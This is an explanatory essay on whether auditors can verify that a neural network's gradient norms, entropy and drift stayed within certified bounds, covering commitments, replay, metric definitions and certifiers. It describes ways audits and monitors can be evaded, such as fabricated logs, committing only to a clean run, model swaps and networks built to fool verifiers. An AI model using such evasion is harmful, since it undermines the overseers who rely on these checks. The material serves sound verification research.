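# Can outsiders verify that a neural network's internal metrics stayed within certified bounds while it ran?

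## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on examples, logging statistics from inside it as it trains. An internal metric is a statistic of this kind, calculated from the network's weights, its output probabilities, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output (activations) or the derivatives that steer its training (gradients), rather than a score on a test. Engineers use internal metrics to notice when a run is going wrong. Some recent proposals would also have regulators, insurers and customers accept these numbers as evidence about a model, although they were not present when the network ran.

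Suppose a developer claims that "the gradient norm never exceeded 10 times its recent average in this run". The gradient norm is roughly how strongly one step of training pulls on the weights. The developer is the party that runs the network and makes the claim. The verifier is the outside party that checks it, here an auditor who arrives a year later, when the run is over and the machines are being used for something else. The developer can produce a chart in which the norm stays low, but the auditor needs much stronger evidence because such a chart is easy to fake.

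The limit of 10 comes from *The Model State Attestation Framework* (Fields, 2026), which proposes that developers divide the gradient norm at every step by its moving average and flag any ratio above about 10. A companion specification, *The Model Attestation Interface (MAI-1)* (Fields, 2026), also from February 2026, calls the missing evidence the "health gap", meaning that no regulator, insurer or auditor can currently verify that a model's internal metrics stayed within certified bounds when it ran. "Certified" here means that some authority set the limits in advance, and does not imply a mathematical proof. Both documents are one person's proposals, and Fields keeps the implementation details in a private version, so they are more useful for stating the problem than for solving it.

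### What happens in training, and what happens in use

Training consists of many repetitions of one step. The developer feeds a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass) and gets predictions. A formula compares the predictions with the right answers and yields a single number, the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad. The backward pass then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of all these derivatives is the gradient, g. Finally the weight update moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

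new weights = old weights − η · g,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer chooses. The gradient norm is the length of g: square every entry, add the squares, take the root. A toy network with two weights and a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has a gradient norm of 0.5.

The company Gensyn trained the language model OPEN-1B so that strangers could check the work. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,957 training steps for 1.61 billion weights. The median gradient norm was 0.129, but at step 43,737 the norm was 6.88, about 53 times the median. After the warm-up period, 99% of steps stayed below 0.383, so the recent average can hardly have been near the 0.69 that would have kept this step within the limit, and the claim is false for OPEN-1B. An outsider can establish this without trusting Gensyn, because the company published the data, the code, the weights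 from every hundredth step, a fingerprint for every step and a tool that reruns any step on ordinary hardware.

After training, the developer usually freezes the weights and starts using the network. In a language model, an inference pass runs the forward pass on the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody supplies a right answer, so there is no loss, backward pass or gradient. Programmers normally turn off gradient computation during inference. *Gradient Modes*, a documentation page for the widely used programming library PyTorch, gives an example of a forward pass run this way, and PyTorch's *inference_mode* page describes a stricter setting that saves time by also dropping some of the bookkeeping.

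"Execution time" can therefore mean either the days or weeks of training steps or the moment in which a finished network answers one request. A bound on the gradient norm applies only to training, including any later training on new data. Entropy and drift make sense in both settings, provided one states which distribution or change is being measured.

Fields conflates the two meanings. The strictest tier of the proposed interface requires a reading of "gradient stability" at every inference, defined using the model's largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences in the weights grow as the weights evolve. During inference the weights are frozen, so there is no such growth to measure. A developer could attach an artificial loss to a live request and run a backward pass to supply the required number, but that number would not show how training went. A gradient bound applies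 to a deployed model only through the model's history.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The auditor's most basic worry is that someone has edited the log since the run. Cryptography has a cheap answer to that.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Suppose the log contains the line "step 43,737: gradient norm 6.88". The developer publishes the hash of that line that day and keeps the line private. A year later, the auditor receives the line, hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. If someone has changed 6.88 to 0.88, the two hashes differ. A commitment is a short fingerprint, such as this hash, that a developer hands over early so that others can detect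 later changes.

A plain hash can reveal a gradient norm, because the norm has few plausible values. A competitor could hash the same line with each of the 10,000 values from 0.00 to 99.99 and see which hash matches. Adding a long random number, called a salt, before hashing prevents this. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses a 256-bit salt for each step's record. The system is for clients who pay an outside company to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) and want to check that the company did the job.

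A long run has tens of thousands of such lines, and a Merkle tree reduces their hashes to one. For eight lines, the developer hashes each line, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, pairs those to get two, and pairs those to get a single root. The developer only has to publish the root. To show later that line 6 belongs to the log, the developer gives the auditor line 6 and three hashes: the hash of line 5, the joint hash of lines 7 and 8, and the joint hash of lines 1 to 4. The auditor combines them and checks whether the result matches the published root. The other seven lines stay private. For a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B, the auditor would need only 17 hashes per line. A Merkle tree can also cover larger data than log lines. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the person training the network posts one root to a shared ledger after every pass through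 the data. That root covers the saved weights, the state of the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and the order of the batches.

### Completeness and soundness

Whatever procedure the auditor settles on, it can fail by rejecting an honest developer or by accepting a dishonest one. Completeness is the guarantee that honest work passes. Soundness is the guarantee that a false claim passes only with a small, stated probability. Nguyen and colleagues write both as probabilities: an honest record should pass with probability at least 1 minus the false-positive rate, and a record that breaks the rules should pass with probability at most the false-negative rate. (Completeness in this sense is a property of the check. It has nothing to do with whether the log has gaps, which is a separate worry.)

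Soundness can be hard to achieve when an auditor checks only a sample of the records. In one example, a developer commits to the records of a 200-step run, and the auditor then picks 10 steps at random and recomputes them. Xia and colleagues calculate that the auditor catches the developer about 41% of the time if 10 of the 200 records would fail the check, 23% if 5 would, and 5% if only 1 would. These odds are a problem for the claim that the gradient norm never exceeded its limit, because a single step over the limit makes the claim false. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false record among 200, an auditor would have to recompute 190 of them.

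Completeness also involves a trade-off, because an honest rerun of a step can differ from the original in the last digits. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in varying order and round as they go. To avoid failing honest developers, an auditor has to allow a margin of error, which dishonest developers can also use. In tests on three small networks, the checks of Nguyen and colleagues rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs.

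### Seven premises

With these ideas in hand, the claim about the gradient norm comes apart into seven premises:

1. Others can recompute the metric.
2. Someone fixed the limit beforehand.
3. The record is complete and unaltered.
4. Its values come from the real run.
5. That run produced the model in use.
6. Staying within the limit means something.
7. The verifier may see the evidence.

The auditor needs premises 1 to 5 to have good reason to believe the claim, at least as a claim about the model being audited. The claim matters only if premise 6 holds, and whether the auditor can inspect anything at all depends on premise 7.

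To recompute the metric, an outsider must know exactly how the "recent average" is defined. Fields uses an exponential moving average, in which older steps count for less and less. *CAST* (2026), a paper on stabilising language-model training, counts a spike whenever the norm exceeds twice the median of the preceding 100 steps. These definitions will flag different steps. The outsider must also know whether the gradient norm was measured before or after clipping. Most developers clip, which means that when the norm exceeds a ceiling, they shrink the gradient to fit before using it. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), on a robot-control model, records which measurement was used for each gradient norm. OPEN-1B's ceiling was 1.0, so no norm measured after clipping could exceed eight times the median. Step 43,737 reached about 53 times the median before clipping, which breaks the limit of 10, but its norm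 after clipping is probably within the limit.

The limit has to be fixed beforehand because a developer who chooses it after seeing the log can always set it just above the highest recorded value. For OPEN-1B, a limit of "60 times" would probably be high enough. Two existing schemes fix related quantities in advance. In *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training that a client has outsourced, the client's side calibrates, before the provider starts work, how far a rerun may deviate. Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer post a full plan of the run, including its data, architecture and settings, before training begins. A dated commitment to the limit would serve the same purpose here.

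The record of a run must be complete, because a log can be entirely genuine and still omit most of the problems that occurred. During the training of the language model in *K2-V2* (2025), a monitor watched for severe jumps in the loss, returned the run to an earlier saved state and restarted it from there. The developers then reconstructed a "clean" run by joining the saved states that led to the final model, and they analysed the abandoned branches separately. The successor report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives counts for a model with 375 billion weights. In the first phase of training, 83 episodes of spiking loss occurred on the path to the final model and 184, or 69% of the total, occurred on branches that were later discarded. Near one step, the run resumed from the same saved state more than forty times. These developers published the discarded episodes, but a developer who committed only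 to the clean path would still pass every hash check. Whether that amounts to cheating depends on what "this run" means, so the claim must define it. A record can also omit settings. *ZERITH V2.5* describes freezing a record of each run and checking against it, but notes that this cannot establish that settings outside the record were the same.

An intact record can still be false. A developer can make a valid commitment to invented numbers by hashing them, and Xia and colleagues state explicitly that sealing a record does not make it truthful. Examining the numbers may not expose the fraud either. When Nguyen and colleagues fabricated runs by replaying statistics from genuine training, none of the statistical detectors they tried could tell the fakes from honest runs. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the computation itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues,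 2026) uses the term computational integrity for assurance that a stated output came from running a stated program on a stated input. The main ways to get this assurance are replay (recomputing part of the run and comparing), a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct, which hides the private inputs) and trusted hardware (a processor that isolates a program and signs a statement of which program it ran).

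Even a true and complete record might belong to another model. A developer could train one network within the certified bounds, show the auditor its log and sell a different network. If the record ends with a hash of the final weights, an auditor who holds the deployed weights can hash them and compare, but a customer who only receives answers over the internet cannot. Any training after the recorded run also changes the weights, and the old log does not cover it.

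Experiments have to establish whether the limit is meaningful, and the early evidence for this one is poor. In the training of a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, *Manacá-1B* (2026), the gradient norm sat near 0.10 for most of the run and jumped as high as 24.5. Each jump passed within a step or two, and the developers describe the run as healthy. A limit of 10 would fail it, and OPEN-1B too. The norm also gives little early warning. *K2-Horizon* reports that a raised gradient norm carried information about a coming loss spike only in the last ten steps before it, which the paper considers close enough to be part of the spike. Fields concedes that two models with identical gradient norms can behave in radically different ways.

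An outside auditor also needs permission to inspect the model and its records. In Xia and colleagues' scheme, the auditor may inspect the model, the saved states and the training batches because the client and the provider have agreed to it. Gensyn opened OPEN-1B's record to everyone. A company with a commercial model has obvious reasons not to agree to an audit or publish its records, and an auditor cannot force it to do either without a contract or a law.

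## What entropy, gradient norms and drift measure

"Gradient norm", "entropy" and "drift" can each be calculated in several ways. If an auditor and a developer use different calculations, the auditor can fail to reproduce the developer's number even with full access, and the two can honestly disagree about whether a run stayed within its limit.

### Gradient norm

The global gradient norm, ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …), covers every weight in the network. Developers also compute norms for single layers. The squares of these norms add, so two layers with norms of 0.3 and 0.4 have a joint norm of 0.5.

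Large models train on many processors at once, and each computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. Suppose one processor gets (0.3, 0.4) and another gets (0.3, −0.4). Both gradients have a norm of 0.5, but their average, which is what changes the weights, is (0.3, 0), with a norm of 0.3. A developer could log either number as "the gradient norm". Batch size also affects the norm, because averaging over more examples cancels more of the noise. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), which compares very small bilingual language models, logged a norm as high as 384.58 and suggests that its small batches may have contributed.

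The ratio to a recent average brings in further choices. An exponential moving average m follows the rule

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · ‖gₜ‖,

where β, a number just below 1, sets how slowly the average forgets. Take OPEN-1B's step 43,737, with its norm of 6.88, and assume that the average stood at the run's median of 0.129 just before. Dividing by the average of the earlier steps gives a ratio of 53. If the average includes the current step, the ratio is 35 with β = 0.99 and 8.6 with β = 0.9. So OPEN-1B breaks Fields's limit of 10 on two of these readings and keeps it on the other. With β = 0.9 and the current step included, no spike of any size could break the limit, because a tenth of the spike is always in the denominator. Fields gives no value for β, and the formula has the same step number above and below the line, which suggests including the current step.

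*Does the Mixer Matter?* flags a step when its gradient norm exceeds five times the median of the preceding 100, a baseline that one spike can't easily distort. This rule flagged 4,089 of 11.6 million steps across 32 runs. *OmniOpt* (2026), a comparison of optimizers, instead uses the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean), the share of steps that spike and the longest unbroken series of spikes. Such summaries can rank runs differently. In *CAST*'s experiments, the method with the largest single norm, 918.79, had 75 spikes relative to its own recent median, while another method had 422.

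Clipping can remove nearly all the variation in gradient norms that are logged afterward. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a pair of open multilingual language models, reports a clipping ceiling of 0.1, so low that clipping acted at almost every step. A log of the clipped norms would be close to a flat line at 0.1, and the spike ratio would stay near 1 even if the norms spiked before clipping.

A log can also miss spikes if the developer records the number infrequently. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) logs the norms of single layers every 50 updates, so a spike that lasts one step has a 1 in 50 chance of appearing. Averaging can hide spikes too. The *Apertus* charts average the norm over 500 or 1,000 steps. If one norm of 6.88 occurs among 499 norms of 0.129, the 500-step average rises only to 0.143, so nobody can check a maximum from the chart.

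Even with all of this settled, the order of addition can change the last digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Donaghy and colleagues list several other reasons why two machines can disagree: some chips round once where others round twice, some treat extremely small numbers as zero, and each brand generates different random numbers from the same seed. Changing the number of processors can also change the order of the training data. For OPEN-1B, they fixed one convention for each of these, and on six machines their software ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard software. An auditor who accepts a small tolerance does not need to fix every convention.

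To get the developer's gradient norm, then, a second party needs:

- the weights just before the step and the exact batch;
- the full loss formula, including any penalty terms;
- the numerical precision;
- the layers included, and the rule for combining processors;
- whether the measurement comes before or after clipping.

The spike ratio also requires the averaging rule, its starting value and an unbroken series of earlier norms.

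### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If one outcome were certain, the entropy would be 0, and three equally likely outcomes would give 1.58 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, and 1.5 bits equals 1.04 nats. The same distribution would therefore meet a limit of "at least 1.2" if the limit were in bits but not if it were in nats.

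The **output entropy** of a language model is the entropy of its probabilities for the next token. OPEN-1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its output entropy can range from 0 to about 17 bits, depending mostly on the text so far. A good model should have low entropy after "The capital of France is" but not after "My favourite", so an output entropy means very little without a list of prompts. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) includes the temperature in its definition of entropy. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, which lowers the entropy from 1.5 to 1.25 bits without changing any weights.

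**Policy entropy** is a metric used in reinforcement learning. In the kind called RLVR, a model writes answers, a program checks and scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy is the model's way of choosing each next token, and policy entropy is the next-token entropy averaged over the answers. Papers compute this average differently. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the entropy at every token in a group of answers and divides by the total number of tokens. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages within each answer and then across answers. Suppose a model writes a two-token answer with 2 bits of entropy at each token and an eight-token answer with 0.5 bits at each. The average over tokens is 0.8 bits, and the average over answers is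 1.25 bits. If the certified floor were 1 bit, the model would fail under the first method and pass under the second.

To recompute a metric, a second party also needs the original prompts and answers. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* measures policy entropy on batches of prompts drawn at random from the training data, and a model that regenerates its answers will usually produce different ones. To save time, developers often generate the answers with a slightly older copy of the model while they train the current copy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) computes entropy from the current copy on text that the older one generated, so a second party who uses the wrong copy will get a different number even with the original answers.

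**Attention entropy** measures how widely the attention heads inside a network spread their weights. When a language model processes a token, each attention layer draws on the earlier tokens through several heads, and each head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the tokens it can attend to. The entropy is low when a head concentrates on one token. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) computes it in nats for each head and averages over positions in the text. Position matters because the maximum entropy rises with the number of tokens a head can attend to, from 2 bits for 4 tokens to 12 bits for 4,096. *Exact Attention Sensitivity* uses a normalised entropy, measured every 10 updates on only the last slice of the batch. The specification therefore has to list the layers, heads, positions and text, as well as any normalisation.

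Attention weights are also hard to extract. Most large models now compute attention with FlashAttention, a fast routine that never writes out the full table of attention scores. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* that reading even the largest score means altering the routine or computing attention a second time, and they consider both unacceptable in a large training run. An auditor with saved model weights and a short text can do the second computation with little compute.

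Huang and colleagues also monitor the entropy of a router. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts") for each token, and its router assigns a probability to every expert. With 128 experts, the entropy of these probabilities is at most 7 bits, or 4.85 nats. A developer who certifies "entropy" for such a model could mean the entropy of any of four distributions.

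### Drift

Drift is a change from a reference state, and the simplest way to measure it is to compare weights. If W₀ holds the reference weights and W the current ones, the weight distance is ‖W − W₀‖. A network whose two weights move from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4) has drifted by 0.5. This is the easiest drift measure to recompute, because it needs only two files of weights and agreement on which ones to count.

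Weight drift can be a poor guide to what the network does, though. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the same vector is added to a router's weights for every expert. This changes all the experts' scores by the same amount, so the routing stays the same. A change that sends every token to the wrong expert could move the weights just as far.

Another approach compares internal representations, meaning the activations that a layer produces. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether inputs that were similar to each other inside the old network are still similar inside the new one. Feed the same M inputs to both networks and put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Then:

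1. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, two M-by-M tables that hold a similarity score for every pair of inputs.
2. Centre both tables, so that their rows and columns average zero.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of each table (the root of its summed squares).

CKA lies between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. With one neuron per network, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose three inputs produce activations of 1, 2 and 3 in the old network. If the same inputs produce 1, 3 and 2 in the new one, CKA is 0.25. If they produce 2, 4 and 6, CKA is 1, because uniform rescaling doesn't change it.

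The CKA score also depends on how many inputs and neurons are used to compute it. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) warns that the standard formula gives inflated scores when neurons greatly outnumber inputs, even for unrelated representations. In one of its tests, adding random noise raised the score. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) offers a correction for the sampling of both inputs and neurons, but Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants the true similarity of two networks, but it matters less to an auditor, who can reproduce the developer's number by using the same layer, inputs, neurons and version of the formula. However, the auditor can't apply a limit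 calibrated on 10,000 inputs to a score computed from 100.

The last approach ignores the inside of the network and compares outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from distribution p to distribution q is

D(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

If a model's probabilities change from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), the KL divergence is 0.25 bits. The entropy is 1.5 bits before and after the change, so an entropy floor would not detect it. KL divergence also depends on the order of the distributions. For (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), it is 0.74 bits in that order and 0.53 bits in reverse.

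*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes using KL divergence to audit models that keep learning after deployment. When the verifier first validates the model, the verifier and the developer agree on a reference set, which is a fixed list of inputs with the probabilities the validated model gives for each. They can then compare any later version on the same inputs. Nagaraj sums the divergences over all the inputs instead of averaging them, so doubling the reference set would roughly double the measured drift. A second party also needs to know the direction of the divergence, its unit and the temperature. For a language model, the parties must also agree on which token positions count.

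### When the drift measures disagree

Nagaraj's study A1 compares KL divergence with weight distance on a toy classifier with 24 weights and a reference set of 80 inputs. Nagaraj moved the weights the same distance from the same starting point in two directions, one along the gradient of the loss and one at right angles to it.

| Weight distance | KL divergence, at right angles | KL divergence, along the gradient |
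|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0194 |
| 0.3 | 0.0764 | 0.1764 |
| 0.5 | 0.2114 | 0.4935 |
| 1.0 | 0.8371 | 2.0040 |

At every distance, the move along the gradient changed the outputs 2.3 to 2.4 times as much. Nagaraj warns that this factor depends on the setup, and a classifier this small doesn't show how large the factor would be in a language model. But one example is enough to show that equal weight distances can produce unequal changes in behaviour. The table also shows that ten times the distance gives about a hundred times the divergence, so a limit on one measure can't be converted into a limit on the other by simple scaling.

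CKA can also miss drift that KL divergence detects. If a network's last layer of activations feeds directly into its output scores, doubling those activations leaves CKA at 1, which indicates no drift. But doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, a KL divergence of 0.085 bits.

A developer of a model that learns continually might prefer to compare the model with its previous version after each small update and add up the divergences. Nagaraj cautions that this sum is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the total change. If a model moves from one distribution to another and back, the sum is positive even though the total change is zero. The sum can also be too small, which is worse for an auditor. Suppose the probability of answering "yes" to a question rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps.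 The divergences for the steps are 0.029, 0.033, 0.041 and 0.064 bits, which add up to 0.17, but the divergence from start to finish is 0.74. Nagaraj adds that any claim of a bound would require the model to keep moving in roughly one direction. The model in this example does, but the sum still misses more than three quarters of the change, and smaller steps would make it miss more. A limit on drift should therefore apply to the divergence between each version and the original reference.

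### Fields's five metrics

Fields proposes to certify five metrics together. The framework is a self-published, theoretical design, and Fields acknowledges that no existing system combines its parts for large models. The formulas draw on established mathematics, but a second party would need much more than the formulas to check the metrics.

| Metric | What the formula measures | What it leaves open |
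|---|---|---|
| Graph smoothness | How much representations differ between connected points of a graph | How to build the graph, and from which layer |
| Entropy floor | Output entropy | Prompts, temperature, unit and averaging |
| Gradient spike ratio | Gradient norm divided by its moving average | Memory of the average, treatment of the current step, clipping |
| Lyapunov stability | How fast a controlled system settles | The system's equations and the function that tracks settling |
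| Input drift | KL divergence between current and reference inputs | How to estimate either distribution |

The gradient spike ratio is the closest to something an outsider could recompute. It needs only two or three more lines of definition and a good enough record of the run. Read literally, the formula divides by an average of the gradient, which is a list of numbers, but the accompanying text makes clear that Fields means an average of its norm. An outsider could also check the entropy floor, given an agreed set of prompts and an averaging rule.

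Lyapunov stability has a precise meaning when a network steers something, such as a robot. It uses a function V that behaves like stored energy. If V always shrinks at a certain rate, the system must settle. For a system in which x changes at the rate −x, the function V = x² shrinks at the rate 2V, which anyone can check with a line of calculus. An auditor who has the controller, the robot's equations, the function V and the region it covers can check a real case the same way, with more work. A chatbot answering questions has no such equations, so an auditor can't do this check on it.

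The other two metrics, graph smoothness and representational drift, are much further from usable. Graph smoothness is measured by the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between representations at connected points. But Fields limits the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, which describe how the graph is connected. For a given graph, doubling every representation quadruples the energy and leaves those eigenvalues unchanged, so the limit does not constrain the energy. Fields calls the last metric "representational drift", but the formula measures the divergence between the inputs that users send and the inputs from the time of validation. It would be zero if someone swapped the model and the distribution of inputs stayed the same. Drift is also hard to estimate. If the reference distribution is just a count of the prompts seen at validation, a single new prompt makes the divergence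 infinite.

### What developers record in practice

Developers already record some of these numbers routinely. Huang and colleagues name gradient norms and parameter norms (a measure of the weights' overall size) as the common monitors, and say frontier developers also use attention entropy, the largest attention score and the similarity of router weights. *K2-V2* lists loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms as its three key signals. In reinforcement learning, developers also record token entropy. For example, *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) plots it and the gradient norm next to the discrepancy between the software that trains the model and the software that generates its answers.

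A parameter norm does not measure drift, because the weights can change a lot while their norm stays the same. For example, the weights (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a norm of 5, but the distance between them is about 1.4.

Developers publish anything from a chart to a full log. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on Portuguese language models, charts the gradient norm over all 195,000 steps of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) charts it for models with 7 and 32 billion weights, smoothing the curves with a 20-step moving average for readability. The *Apertus* developers went further and made their report public on Weights & Biases, a service many developers use to log their runs. The model card for Marin 32B, a language model from the open community project Marin, links to logs on the same service.

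Marin's run shows why a log needs a history of settings beside it. The project's retrospective gives a typical gradient norm of about 0.2. The clipping ceiling was 1.0 until around step 56,400, when the team lowered it to 0.2, hoping to prevent loss spikes. At about step 72,200 they added a filter that compared the size of each weight update with the mean and standard deviation of recent updates over a 128-step window. They then accidentally switched the filter off for a few thousand steps. The batch size went from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 and back as the hardware changed; Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) explains that the team moved to another generation of chips when the original ones became scarce. A norm after clipping could therefore be as high as 1.0 at step 50,000 but only 0.2 at step 60,000, and an auditor who applied the final settings to the whole run would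 get many of the numbers wrong.

*K2-V2* scores each loss value by its distance from a rolling median, in units of the typical deviation, and flags scores above 5. For branches of the run that the developers later abandoned, it takes the median and deviation from the branch that succeeded. That is a sensible way to study failures afterwards, but nobody could have computed those scores during the run, because nobody yet knew which branch would succeed.

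Outsiders can use saved weights to compute some metrics that a developer did not log. OPEN-1B's log has the gradient norm before clipping at every step and weight norms every 100 steps. Its weights were also saved every 100 steps, so anyone can choose a reference set after training and compute the output entropy, weight distance, CKA or KL divergence at those steps. Recomputing the gradient norm of a particular step takes more work because it requires the exact batch and the weights just before that step, and rebuilding those weights can mean rerunning up to 99 earlier steps.

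## What it means to certify a bound

Two parties who can compute the same number still have to agree on what certifying a limit on it means. People use "certified bound" for at least four things: a limit declared before the run, a range measured on earlier healthy runs, a theorem that covers every input in some region, and a limit the program itself enforces. Each needs different evidence and can fail in a different way.

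### Limits declared in advance

*ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) describes a toolkit, released in May 2026, for training simulated drones. Before training, the developer writes the planned thresholds to a file, and the software returns the file's hash. The software then builds "watchdogs" from the same file, each with a metric name, a threshold and an action. A watchdog halts the run when its metric crosses the threshold, and the software saves the recent metrics, including the gradient norms.

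In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues trained a network to imitate a scripted pilot. They had declared that it must reach its goal in at least 85% of test flights. It fell short, and the software stopped the pipeline before the next stage. They then tried a larger network, which cut the training error about fortyfold, and held it to the same 85%. It flew out of the arena in all 200 flights without reaching the goal or hitting an obstacle. A developer who could choose the criterion afterwards might have reported the low training error and the lack of collisions.

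In the same project, one watchdog was supposed to detect overfitting, which means doing much better on the training data than on fresh data. The larger network's error on fresh data ended at four times its training error, but the watchdog did not trigger because the code that loaded the declared limits had a bug. The hash of the limits file would still have matched. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the limit was in force during the run, as well as a copy of the hash from before the run.

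### Ranges calibrated on earlier runs

Developers can also measure what is normal and set the limit from that. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for a language model's "persona" in *The Assistant Axis*, a paper from Anthropic and others. They averaged the model's activations when it answered as itself, and subtracted the average when it fully played other characters, such as a ghost or a pirate. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and how far an activation lies along it (its projection) is an internal metric of how assistant-like the model is at that moment. They computed projections for 912,000 responses and took the 25th percentile as the lower limit.

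The responses were in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, checked the limit in 30 other languages on one of the same models, Qwen3-32B. In all 30, the model's average state was below the limit even when nobody had asked it to play a role. The average tended to be further below the limit in languages with less text on the web. An auditor who applied the English limit to a service in Swahili would report a breach during ordinary operation. A calibrated range is valid only under conditions like those that produced it, so the certificate has to list those conditions.

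Some regularities carry over to new training runs better than numerical ranges do. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that infers invariants from tutorial programs and checks them during new runs. Invariants are rules that should hold throughout a sound training run. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real training errors that had raised no alarm, and the tool caught 18, which is a good result, but the runs with the other two errors would have passed its checks.

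### Theorems about a region

A theorem can cover inputs that nobody has tried. It usually relies on a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that moving the input by a distance ε can change the output by at most L · ε. Suppose an image classifier gives "seven" a score of 9 and the next-highest answer a score of 6, so the gap is 3, and that L = 5 for this gap. Changing the image by 0.5 can move the gap by at most 2.5, so the answer has to stay "seven". Changing it by 0.7 could move the gap by 3.5, so the answer is no longer guaranteed, although it may well stay the same. One way to get L is to work out the most each layer can stretch a vector and multiply the results.

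A program that applies a correct theorem can still have bugs that make its certificates wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, attacked an earlier certifier of this kind. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a network and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour the same, until a bug made the certifier compute a tiny L. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and safe from small changes. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had certified. Their own certifier has a machine-checked proof about its code, which rules out bugs like this one.

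A bound on a network's full-precision output also need not hold for the deployed network, which rounds as it computes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) make this point in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

A bound can also be true but too loose to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights of language models throughout training so that a Lipschitz bound held at every step. A model with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly. To match an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. In the model with that looser bound, the largest activation on a batch of 393,000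 tokens was 160, far below the worst case the bound allows.

One remedy is to prove less, and to do it when the proof is needed. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do this for a simulated satellite approaching another. Their safety argument uses a barrier function, which gives each state of the satellite a number that is at least zero where the satellite starts and negative wherever it is unsafe. If this number can never become negative as the satellite moves, the satellite stays safe. The barrier function is also a neural network, so someone has to check that it meets these conditions. A check of all states for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons had not finished after two hours.

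The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues instead computes, every tenth of a second, which states the satellite could soon reach. If any of them is unsafe, it checks the barrier function's conditions in that neighbourhood only. Each step took less than 16 milliseconds on average. The result depends heavily on how far ahead the monitor predicts. For one faulty barrier function, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated flights when predicting 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when predicting 20 seconds ahead. A pass therefore covers the next few seconds of one flight and does not show that the barrier function is sound elsewhere, and even this assumes that the equations of motion and the limits on thrust are right.

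### Limits that the program enforces

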